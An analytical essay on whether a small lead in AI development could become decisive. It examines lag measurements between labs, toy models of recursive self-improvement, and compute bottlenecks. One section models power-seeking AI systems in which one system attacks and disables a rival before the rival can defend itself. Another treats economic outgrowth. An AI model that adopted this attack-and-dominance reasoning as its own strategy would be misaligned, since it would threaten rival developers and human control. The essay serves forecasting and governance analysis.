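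These figures mostly measure how far a group of followers is behind the front. Bostrom's argument concerns the gap between first and second place, which is shorter because the leading American companies are close together. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, until February 2024. The lead then changed 17 times by June 2026, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

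Seven weeks is at best a rough guide to the lead. A model can lose first place to its own developer's next model, which doesn't show how far behind rivals are. Many changes in first place also depend on score differences too small to be certain. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro came out two weeks after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and scored 157.7 to its 156.6. Epoch AI gives each score an uncertainty range of about ten points, so the two companies may have been level.

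### The models that outsiders can't test

All these measurements start from the day a model becomes available, but a developer has its model before then. Lambert thinks that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months and very likely have far better models internally. We can correct for this if we know the delays:

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

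Suppose Birch releases a model that matches one Alder released four months earlier. If Alder tested its model for two months before release and Birch tested for a week, Birch is almost six months behind.

Developers rarely publish these delays. scaling01 found one in Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview. Staff could use the model, though perhaps not the same version, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. At launch, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations. OpenAI gives only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra, and has published mathematics from a model it has not released. The measured lag does not include models that are never released.

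Trailing developers are starting to delay public releases too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first. If every developer waited equally long, the measured lags would be accurate again, although the public would see every model late.

Restricted release also removes one way to imitate, because Birch can't train on answers it can't get. This may already have happened with hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at it. The government testers switched off the American models' safeguards against hacking requests, but the public versions have them, so a rival that copies from those versions would collect few examples of the skill.

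Announcing a restricted model still proves that such a model is possible, and withholding it has a drawback. Lambert points out that if AI systems come to improve themselves partly by learning from users, the developers that release quickly will benefit most.

A lead is how long Birch will take to match Alder's present ability. The figures above instead measure how long ago Alder was where Birch is now, which is easier because it needs no forecast. The two are equal only if Birch follows Alder's path at the same pace. scaling01 estimated the forward-looking lag by extending the trends on Epoch's index. On those trends, the two Chinese companies closest to the front would match Mythos Preview about nine months after its launch, and Chinese models as a whole would match it after eleven. These extrapolations rest on a few models and an estimated index score for Mythos Preview, but they are about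 twice the backward-looking figure.

### Weeks, months and the final phase

scaling01 cites a measure on which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a leader seven weeks ahead can complete tasks about 1.3 times as long as its rival can. A four-month lead makes that 2 times, and a seven-month lead about 3.4 times. Such a leader has a better product, but it is hard to see how it could overwhelm anyone.

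A lead of the same number of months will mean a larger gap in capability if the doubling time shrinks. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that the model was six months behind, a smaller lag than earlier Chinese models had, but added that "the months are denser now".

If the interval lasts three years and the leads stay as they are, several systems will probably arrive close together. When the leader finished, a rival seven weeks behind would have less than two months to go, and one seven months behind would be 29 months in. If the final phase, after the crossover point, took up the last year, even the slower rival would already be five months into it. Several states and companies would then have AI nearly as capable as the leader's.

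Now suppose the final phase takes three weeks. The rival seven weeks behind would still be four weeks short of the crossover point when the leader reached superintelligence, so a lead that looks trivial today would be enough for a single winner. But the gap might not be seven weeks by then, and today's measurements are too coarse to distinguish a two-week lead from a ten-week one. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before its launch, twice the length of the final phase in this example.

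## AI-driven research and the growth of a lead

Human researchers could hardly take AI through its whole final phase in three weeks, so people who expect a phase that short are assuming a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and so becomes better at improving it further. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, disagree. In their models, progress can slow down even when AI does all the research, because new ideas get harder to find or something else, such as computing power, runs short. A lead also depends on whether the gains from the loop stay with the developer that started it.

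### How the loop works

Software here means everything in an AI system except the chips, including its design, training methods and data. When software quality doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. Researchers measure the strength of the loop by *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) give the example of doubling the number of researchers. If software efficiency also doubles, *r* is 1, and if it quadruples, *r* is 2.

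Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. To double software quality, a developer must multiply all the research it has ever done by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. But after each doubling, the same chips do research twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

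In this table, the first doubling takes four months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months for 5 doublings | Months for 10 doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.71 | 11 | 13 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 16 | 25 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 124 | 4,092 |

The loop speeds up by itself if *r* is above 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1 unless somebody adds chips or people. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Cotra's names for these outcomes, "foom" and "fizzle". At *r* = 2, an endless series of doublings would fit into 14 months. That can't happen, so software must at some point reach a limit on how much useful work it can get out of a chip.

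### Two developers in the loop

Suppose Alder's AI takes over its research in month 0, and Birch's AI does the same, with equally good software, *L* months later. What follows is a toy model. It assumes that:

- AI does all the research at both firms from those dates on;
- twice as many chips do twice as much research;
- neither firm gains or loses chips;
- *r* and the ceiling are the same for both;
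- neither firm learns anything from the other.

If the firms have equally many chips, the lead stays at *L* months and only the gap in capability changes, as with Kokotajlo's two identical cars. With *r* = 2, a first doubling that takes four months, a ceiling ten doublings up and a lead of two months, Alder's software is 1.4 times as good as Birch's when Birch enters the loop. It is 32 times as good when Alder reaches the ceiling, a little after month 13. Birch reaches the ceiling two months later, which closes the gap. Alder is more than eight times ahead for slightly less than two months, which leaves little time to make the advantage permanent. With *r* = 0.5, the gap only shrinks, from 1.5 times at the start to 1.05 times about three years later.

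Now give Birch half as many chips as Alder. At every level of software quality, it does research at half Alder's speed, so it needs twice as long to reach the ceiling. If Alder takes *T* months, Birch takes 2*T* and starts *L* months late, so it finishes *L* + *T* months after Alder. The lead has grown by the whole length of Alder's passage. If Birch has a fraction *f* of Alder's chips, the general formula is:

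final lead = *L* + *T* × (1/*f* − 1)

With a starting lead of four months, the final lead in months is as follows.

| Alder's passage | Birch has half the chips | Equal chips | Birch has twice the chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 7 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 12 months | 16 | 4 | Birch finishes 2 months earlier |
| 36 months | 40 | 4 | Birch finishes 14 months earlier |

As the passage gets longer, starting first matters less and having more chips matters more. If Alder has both advantages, a longer passage doesn't help Birch catch up. Suppose the passage takes 36 months and has ten doublings, with *r* = 2. When Alder finishes, Birch has completed nearly six doublings if the firms have equal chips, but fewer than two if Birch has half as many.

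Some of the assumptions exaggerate this effect. When many researchers work at once, they duplicate some of each other's work, so halving the chips might cut research output by less than half. If Birch needed 1.6 times as long as Alder instead of twice, the lead would grow by 0.6*T*. The number of chips also wouldn't stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second loop, in which a better model earns its developer more revenue, which buys more chips and data. They think this is already happening at individual firms. This loop takes longer than rewriting software, so it matters most when the interval is long, and it would widen the lead of whichever firm's products sell best.

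The assumption that neither firm learns from the other is false today. Chinese models trail American ones by only about seven months, although most Chinese developers have far less computing power. In the toy model, a firm with a tenth of Alder's chips would need thirty years to repeat three years of Alder's research. The comparison is rough because people still do much of today's research, but followers must be getting much of their progress from the leaders. A follower that can copy every advance within seven months is never more than seven months behind. The toy model therefore fits a race in which the leader has stopped the copying.

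### Do the gains stay inside one project?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky had popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and Cunningham and colleagues think he may have coined it. He argued that an AI able to redesign itself would use the gains from each improvement to make the next, without waiting for anyone else. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. As they added layers of uranium and graphite, the reaction kept dying out until each splitting atom set off slightly more than one other on average. After that, the reaction grew by itself. In his view, a project that crossed a similar threshold could pull away from rivals that were only slightly behind.

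Hanson pointed out that plenty of firms make tools that help to make better tools, and none has taken over the world that way. He imagined a company called UberTool that tried, and asked why it should beat an economy of specialists who trade with each other. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse and other ways of working with computers in the 1960s. Engelbart hoped that better tools would help his group design still better ones. The tools were important, but the group didn't pull far ahead, and other organisations took up its ideas.

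Yudkowsky replied that the loop was too weak because Engelbart's tools had left their users' brains unchanged, whereas an AI that improved its own intelligence would get better at making further improvements. He also doubted that AIs with very different designs could easily share what they had learned.

Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the subject in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without studying any human games. Within three days, it could win 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence that one fairly simple design could overtake years of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson thought that success at one narrow game showed little about systems that have to do many different things.

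The development of language models has since partly supported both Yudkowsky and Hanson. One general design, trained at great scale, has done better than collections of specialised programs, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But these models needed enormous amounts of text written by other people and chips made by other companies, and several developers reached similar results within months of each other, as Hanson would have predicted.

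Developers also sell the systems that speed up their own research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, accounts for 4.5% of all public code contributions on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Birch's engineers can likewise pay to use Alder's AI, so Birch gets part of the speedup too. If Alder kept its best system to itself, it could use the chips that had been serving customers for its own research. Near the end of a fast loop, that might be worth more than the lost revenue.

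Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue in *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025) that how concentrated power becomes depends on what the AI is improving. If it improves only software, a single firm can run the whole loop on chips it already has, and they expect power to become concentrated in one company or country. A "full-stack" explosion, in which AI also improves chip technology and increases chip production, needs many industries in many countries, so they expect it to spread power more widely. They think it might start more gradually but could eventually become very fast. Their argument supports Bostrom's link between a short interval and a single winner because the quickest kind of explosion needs the least outside help, though Bostrom's reason is different.

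A country that controlled the whole supply chain could still run a full-stack explosion by itself. A software explosion could happen in more than one place if a rival had enough chips and an AI of about the same quality.

### Estimates of *r*

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated that *r* would be between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI takes over AI research, with a middle estimate of 1.2. At 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and at 3.6 it takes 0.6 times as long. They also guessed that full automation would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, and that software could improve by 6 to 16 powers of ten before reaching a ceiling.

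They ran their model many times with values drawn from these ranges and concluded that the loop would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. They gave about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

The estimate of the ceiling is especially speculative. One author explained on LessWrong that he had interviewed various people about how far software efficiency could rise beyond the human brain's, then asked others to review the results. He agreed that it was fair to call the range much too narrow, and that a wider one would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

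A higher ceiling allows a much larger gap between two developers. In the example with a two-month lead and *r* = 2, Alder was 32 times ahead at a ceiling of ten doublings. At a ceiling of twenty doublings, a factor of about a million, it would be more than 20,000 times ahead. Birch would still reach the ceiling two months after Alder.

Estimates of *r* come from dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, and both rates are uncertain. This ratio equals *r* when progress is steady. Cunningham and colleagues take software efficiency to have tripled each year. They assume that research effort tripled too, since both research staff and the chips used for experiments grew at about that rate. These figures give an *r* of 1.

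Other estimates in their survey put software progress as high as tenfold a year, which would make *r* about 2.1. But effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If software progress hasn't sped up to match, *r* is lower than these estimates imply.

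Ho and Whitfill think experts disagree about a software explosion mainly because the evidence is weak, owing to problems with both the data and the models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Since this would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

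### Waiting for chips

A thousand extra AI researchers are of limited use if they all have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Experiments already take up most research computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power on experiments and 10% on the final training runs of its models. More or better researchers might compensate for scarce chips by choosing experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far they can, but the results were inconclusive.

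Better software may also need more chips to be worth anything. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that software for training language models improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which *C* is capability, *A* is software efficiency and *T* is the computing power used for training:

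*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If *T* stays fixed, better software raises capability only until *A* equals *T*, so a software loop on a fixed number of chips would stall there. A more hopeful reading is that developers may have found methods that work at large scale because they planned to build large systems. Had they expected their supply of chips to stay the same, they might have looked for different methods.

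AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI cuts the computing power needed for one of them a hundredfold, the total falls by slightly less than half. Even an infinite improvement in that process would only double overall efficiency. Some processes also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls. A spurt would widen Alder's lead in capability only until the easy gains ran out, after which Birch could catch up.

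Each round of the loop also involves a delay, because developers have to train, test and install a new system before it can do any research for them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay between an improvement in capability and the faster research that results. If these delays meant that software quality always took at least a month to double, a two-month lead would never be worth more than a factor of four, however high *r* was. The factor of 32 in the toy model depends on final doublings that take only days.

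If chips are the bottleneck, progress is slower, but the firm with the most chips has a greater advantage. Clever AI researchers can't easily make up for a rival's shortage of chips if every idea needs an experiment. Evidence for bottlenecks therefore weakens the case for a very short passage to superintelligence more than it weakens the case for a single winner.

Even a loop that keeps accelerating might not produce AI that is good at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as writing more efficient training code, from the "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy. They expect acceleration first in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, including programming and much of mathematics. Alder could then be far ahead in software research and only slightly ahead in diplomacy, factory management or military planning.

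### AI research in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch's Capabilities Index to estimate how strong the loop is now. In their model, doubling software quality adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If *r* is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double the speed of research, which means each point must speed it up by about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time there was little firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. A recent survey of Anthropic engineers put the speed-up from using Claude at about fourfold, or about 9% for each of the 16 points. At that rate, a doubling of software quality raises research speed by about half. The next doubling then takes around 1.35 times as long unless developers add chips or staff, so the feedback loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

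The conclusion depends heavily on *r*. With the higher estimate of 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, and the same 9% would exceed it. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate, and making engineers faster speeds up research as a whole by less, since research also needs chips. They also note that the gain per point has been rising, so an average over the past eighteen months understates the present strength of the loop. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

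METR (2026), which tests what AI systems can do without human help, had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey of this kind. In reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because it was small and its questions were too coarse. METR also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. The toy model above has the same gap because it starts only when AI does all the research, and by then partial automation may already have widened Alder's lead.

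More direct evidence comes from Anthropic's records of its own work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index that Anthropic published in September 2026, which rates AI's role in the work on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic built the index from internal documents and Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them.

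Anthropic also says that it has not seen a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. The two findings are compatible, because if AI did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else got faster, research as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI helps with much of the other 74% too, but The Next Web reports that Anthropic's engineers now produce so much code with Claude that human review has become the constraint. If code review took a fifth of the total time and nobody could speed it up, research could go at most five times as fast.

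About 30,000 AI agents were working on research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August. A rival with half as many chips might be able to run only 15,000 agents of the same quality, which is the disadvantage the toy model describes.

Public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up research inside a company, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, so outsiders have to rely on what developers choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls such releases "patchy" and warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or rule out. If Alder's gain per point rose from 9% to 15%, Birch might likewise learn of it only from the next model Alder chose to release.

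## Turning a capability lead into dominance

Suppose Alder's AI is sixteen times as capable as Birch's. That gap doesn't by itself give Alder control of anything new. To dominate, Alder has to use it to disable, buy or outgrow its rivals before Birch catches up or finds a defence. A four-month lead is long enough if this takes a week, but not if it takes three years.

### Lag, attack and defence

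Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built their model around this comparison, in a draft they posted for comment. It has two AI systems that both want power. The first tries to disable the second permanently, and the second tries to put a defence in place before that happens. Four lengths of time decide the outcome:

- takeoff time, from a system's creation until it acts on its own and is able to mount an attack or a defence;
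- lag, their name for the lead;
- attack time, which the first system needs to plan and carry out its attack;
- defence time, which the second needs to plan and carry out its defence.

Takeoff in this sense can be much shorter than the interval, because a system may be able to attack before it is superintelligent.

If we count from the start of Alder's takeoff, its system can attack after the takeoff time plus the attack time. Birch's system has a defence after the lag, plus the takeoff time, plus the defence time. Alder wins if its total is smaller:

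takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels:

attack < lag + defence

Suppose Alder is 49 days ahead. A 30-day attack succeeds however fast Birch works, because Birch's system can't do anything until day 49. If the attack takes 180 days, Birch has 131 days to prepare a defence.

Nobody knows these times in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model them as bell curves and calculate the chance of a single winner. They give two examples, in which we can read the times as days.

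| | Average lag | Average attack time | Average defence time | Chance of a single winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 | 6 | 3 | Almost 1 |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 | 30 | 3 | About 0.003 |

In the first example, Alder attacks 57 days before Birch is ready. In the second, Birch is ready 12 days before the attack. The results are close to certain because the bell curves are narrow, with standard deviations of one to three days. If the standard deviations in the second example were ten times as large, the chance of a single winner would be about 39%. That figure is rough because curves that wide allow negative durations. With the original curves, increasing the lag from 15 days to 33 would also raise the chance, from 0.3% to about 92%.

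The model also works with vaguer beliefs. Alder always wins if the attack is quicker than the lag or if it is quicker than the defence. Someone who expects a lag of months, and attacks and defences that take days, might put the chance that neither condition holds at 8%. The chance of a single winner is then at least 92%.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it fairly likely that attacks will be quicker than defences, based on an argument from computer security. If Alder and Birch each have time to find one flaw in Birch's systems, they will probably find different ones, and Birch will leave the flaw Alder found unrepaired. If both put in much more effort, Birch may find nearly all of its flaws, which would give defence the advantage.

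### How speed comes back in

It is surprising that takeoff time cancels out, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that this conflicts with Bostrom's claim that a steep final phase favours the leader. Their result depends on the assumptions that both systems take equally long to take off, that neither acts before its own takeoff ends, and that the outcome of an attack depends only on timing.

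If the takeoff times differ, they no longer cancel. In the toy model of the software loop, a developer with half the chips might need twice as long. If Alder's takeoff lasts six months and Birch's lasts twelve, Birch falls another six months behind, and it would fall further behind if both takeoffs were proportionally longer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention another possible cause, an "alignment tax", meaning that making a system safe also slows its progress. In that case a careless developer would gain time on a careful one.

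Birch's staff or government could also repair software, disconnect important machines from the internet and guard its data centres before Birch's own system is ready. If this takes *H* days from the start of Alder's takeoff, Birch is safe when *H* is less than Alder's takeoff time plus its attack time. Birch could do a lot of this work during a year-long takeoff but almost none during a week-long one.

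Faster progress probably also changes the lag, the attack time and the defence time. Suppose Birch is 60 days behind Alder, Alder's attack takes 90 days and Birch's defence takes 20. Birch is then ready on day 80, ten days before the attack. If faster progress halves the attack and defence times, Alder needs 45 days and Birch needs 70, so Alder wins. But if it halves the lag too, Birch needs only 40 days and survives. Leaving the lag unchanged repeats the mistake in Kokotajlo's original argument in another form, since speeding everything up equally doesn't change who wins. A short interval favours a single winner only if it shortens attacks by more than it shortens the lag and the defence together.

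Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that the shape of takeoff would matter again if an attack's chance of success depended on how capable the two systems are. That assumption seems more realistic than their simple model, because a system that has just crossed the threshold for attacking is surely less dangerous than one that crossed it a month ago and has improved a hundredfold since.

### When the leader would rather wait

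In the simple model, the leader attacks automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it choose, by comparing the average value of attacking with the value of leaving its rival alone. If *p* is its chance of success, it should attack when:

*p* > (value of not attacking − value of failing) ÷ (value of winning − value of failing)

Suppose winning is worth 100 to Alder's system, and leaving Birch alone is worth 60. If a failed attack is worth 0, the system should attack only if its chance of success is above 60%. If failure does little harm and is worth 55, the threshold falls to about 11%. If failure means ruin and is worth −300, the threshold rises to 90%. The penalty might be retaliation, or the loss of trade with a rival that makes things the attacker needs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect that without a substantial penalty, the leader will attack almost every time and the follower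 will almost always prepare a defence, because being disabled is the follower's worst outcome.

Doubt about who is ahead makes an attack less attractive. Suppose one system is six months ahead of the other, an attack takes two months and a defence takes one. If Alder's system is ahead, its attack comes five months before Birch's defence. If it is behind, its attack comes seven months too late, and Birch may have struck first. A system that gives each case a 50% chance would do better to defend itself. Developers that keep their best models private add to this doubt. The model doesn't allow deals, which is why its result differs from what political scientists usually expect. They expect rivals who know each other's strength to be less likely to fight, because such rivals can strike a deal.

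A larger number of rivals also favours defence. Alder has to win the race against each of them, divide its resources between the attacks, and defend against attacks from all of them. If it has an 80% chance of defeating each of five rivals, and the chances are independent, it has a 33% chance of defeating them all. However, one attack might disable several rivals if their systems share a flaw.

The model is about AI systems fighting each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt it would apply to an AI trying to overpower humanity. They think such a conflict would be much more like a conventional war than a hacking contest.

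### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader might also win without attacking anyone, by growing until its rivals no longer matter. Davidson explores this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative.

If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size never changes. But once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, and growth may keep speeding up. Davidson illustrates this with a formula in which *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant:

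*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

The larger economy speeds up sooner. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%, and *k* is set so that the larger economy would become infinite in year 30.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 15 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 27 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 29.7 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

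Real growth would stop at some limit, but by then the smaller country could be irrelevant.

This assumes that the two countries don't trade. If they do, trading partners grow together as a bloc, and a bloc of all the other countries would outgrow one with 25% of world output, like the United States. To outgrow the world, a country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output at the start. Davidson thinks an AI lead could get the US there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he says a similar rise would put the US at about 70%, presumably by multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's, now one to three, by eight. The US and its allies together already have more than half.

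Cutting off trade would be expensive, because no country can make everything it needs. For example, the US would have to reinvent the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for producing advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, but if the economy were doubling every few months, growth would soon make up the loss. The US could also use the threat of a break to get better terms of trade, or withdraw gradually.

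Davidson takes diffusion more seriously. The leader has to discover new technologies, but others can copy them by buying a robot and taking it apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the US, so American AI would be worth most if it instructed workers in foreign factories, such as those in Germany. The new robots, and any robots they built, would then be in Germany. American companies would compete to make these sales, and the government would have to stop them, which would lower American incomes. He thinks stopping them would take a large, well-coordinated effort, perhaps by a small group that had seized power, or by an American-led alliance that extended its restrictions on chip exports to authoritarian countries.

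Members of such an alliance might also hesitate because some of them could later outgrow the rest. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a binding promise could overcome this worry, and a single country wouldn't have this problem, since its government could stop any region from breaking away.

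Space might make a temporary lead permanent, because the lead would have to last only until the leader had claimed most of the Sun's energy. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth. If a country had 90% of world output when it became possible to collect the rest, and it claimed 90% of it, the others could copy its technology later and still never catch up.

Davidson thinks one company could also outgrow the world, though he considers it unlikely. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, then more physical capital than everyone else combined. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If the company bought $1 trillion of it and doubled its capital every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson originally expected capital to double about once a year just after human-level AI arrives. At that rate, the company would need more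 than eight years to reach $400 trillion, even if everyone else's capital stopped growing. He later revised his view because the company could wait until after a software explosion, when its AI would be much better at designing machines that build other machines.

### Leads that grow and leads that fade

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, by Tobias Sytsma of the research organisation RAND, examines more generally when an early economic lead grows by itself. It models a leading and a following bloc and tracks the gaps in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and the hardware they run it on. Wider use gives the leader experience that improves its AI, better AI gets used more widely, and the income pays for more hardware. Meanwhile the follower copies and invests, which closes part of each gap every year.

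With plenty of hardware, the lead compounds if

*β* × *ρ* > *a* × *b*

where *β* is how strongly wider use improves the AI, *ρ* is how strongly better AI increases its use, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would close by themselves. If both gaps close at 20% a year, the right-hand side is 0.04, and the lead compounds if *β* and *ρ* are both above 0.2. No software explosion is necessary.

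Scarce hardware stops the leader from using its AI as widely as it would like, which helps the follower. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, all the gaps close at 15% a year, *β* is 0.2 and *ρ* is 0.4. With plenty of hardware, the lead would compound, since *βρ* (0.08) is greater than 0.15² (0.0225). With scarce hardware, the lead would slowly fade if the leader's extra spending on hardware were equivalent to about 5% of its output. By the same formulas, the lead would compound at about 6.5%, because the leader would then ease its hardware shortage faster than the follower could.

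If AI improves itself strongly enough for the quality gap to grow without any of this, the lead compounds whatever the other values are.

Sytsma ran 4,000 20-year simulations, with values drawn at random from wide ranges and a head start for the leader of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about a fifth of the runs the lead was of the fading kind, and this share hardly depended on the head start. The head start had more effect on the size of the gap. With three months, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39% to 46% of runs, depending on how quickly investment responded. With 24 months, it did so in 58% to 62%.

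These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the range of inputs tested. Sytsma drew the self-improvement value evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so the leader's advantage in AI quality grew by itself in about five runs out of eight. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 were of this type. In the runs where the lead compounded without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader's income was on average only about 30% larger after 20 years. The model also leaves out alliances, war and loss of control over the AI.

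Even with self-improving AI, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to open. If the interval lasts three years or less, most of the economic divergence would come after superintelligence, so a leader relying on that divergence would have to hold off its rivals for years.

### How large a gap is enough?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that there may be no level above which AI gives its owner power over anyone whose AI is weaker, though many people imagine one. If AI improves in small steps, a country with level-30 AI might be able to dominate one with level 15, but not one with level 29. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country might need to gain a very large lead quickly to overcome an enemy's nuclear weapons, either through new kinds of weapons or much better strategic decisions.

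A lead of a few months spans more levels, and more doublings, when progress is faster. So the objection is strong when progress is slow but much weaker near the end of a very short interval.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that anyone will get so far ahead. Larger models may bring diminishing returns, so that catching up takes fewer resources than advancing the frontier, and rivals can steal the leader's model. Observers generally place AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, where the highest level would stop the most capable states. Rivals that expect to lose might also turn to sabotage or missile strikes.

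Some kinds of dominance require things that take time to make. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, so an AI that could design a better drone might still have to wait for ordinary factories to build a million of them.

Experiments take time too. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated an agent that makes discoveries by testing one idea after another. Intelligence is the probability that it picks the best available idea instead of a random one, and each test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. If *β* now stands for this probability, and *r* is the share of ideas that would work, the agent's chance of picking a useful idea is:

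*β* + (1 − *β*) × *r*

If 5% of the ideas would work, an agent with a *β* of 0.9 picks a useful one 90.5% of the time and an agent with a *β* of 0.1 does so 14.5% of the time, so the first is about six times as fast. Its advantage grows as useful ideas become rarer, but it can't exceed nine times (0.9 ÷ 0.1). In the simulations, the advantage ranged from 1.8 to 8.9 times.

The time per test mattered much more. A perfect chooser needed about 9 units of time to finish with digital tests, and 902 when each test took 100 times as long, as a physical experiment might. Luuk concludes that a superintelligence would need months or years to develop major new physical technology, but he accepts that purely digital work could go very fast.

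The limit of nine times comes from how Luuk defines intelligence, and a real superintelligence might also design better experiments, learn more from each one or run thousands at once. He also doesn't model a race. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, slow experiments would set a minimum attack time for any weapon that doesn't exist yet. If Alder has a four-month lead and its new weapon needs two years of tests, Birch catches up with 20 months left to respond, though its defence may need tests as well. An attack through computer networks has no such minimum, unless the target has steps that someone must approve. When Luuk added ten such steps to a digital task, the more intelligent agent's advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

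### Four years with the only bomb

While it was the only country with nuclear weapons, the United States did not always get its way, even on matters much smaller than world domination. In June 1948, the Soviet Union closed the land routes to West Berlin, and the Americans responded by flying in food and coal.

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a leader that is 49 months ahead wins if its attack takes less than 49 months. The US had such a lead in nuclear weapons but did not win, either because an attack would have taken longer or because it chose not to attack. Both explanations are plausible. The US began with a handful of bombs and needed years to build more, and its leaders had strong reasons not to start another war and kill millions of people.

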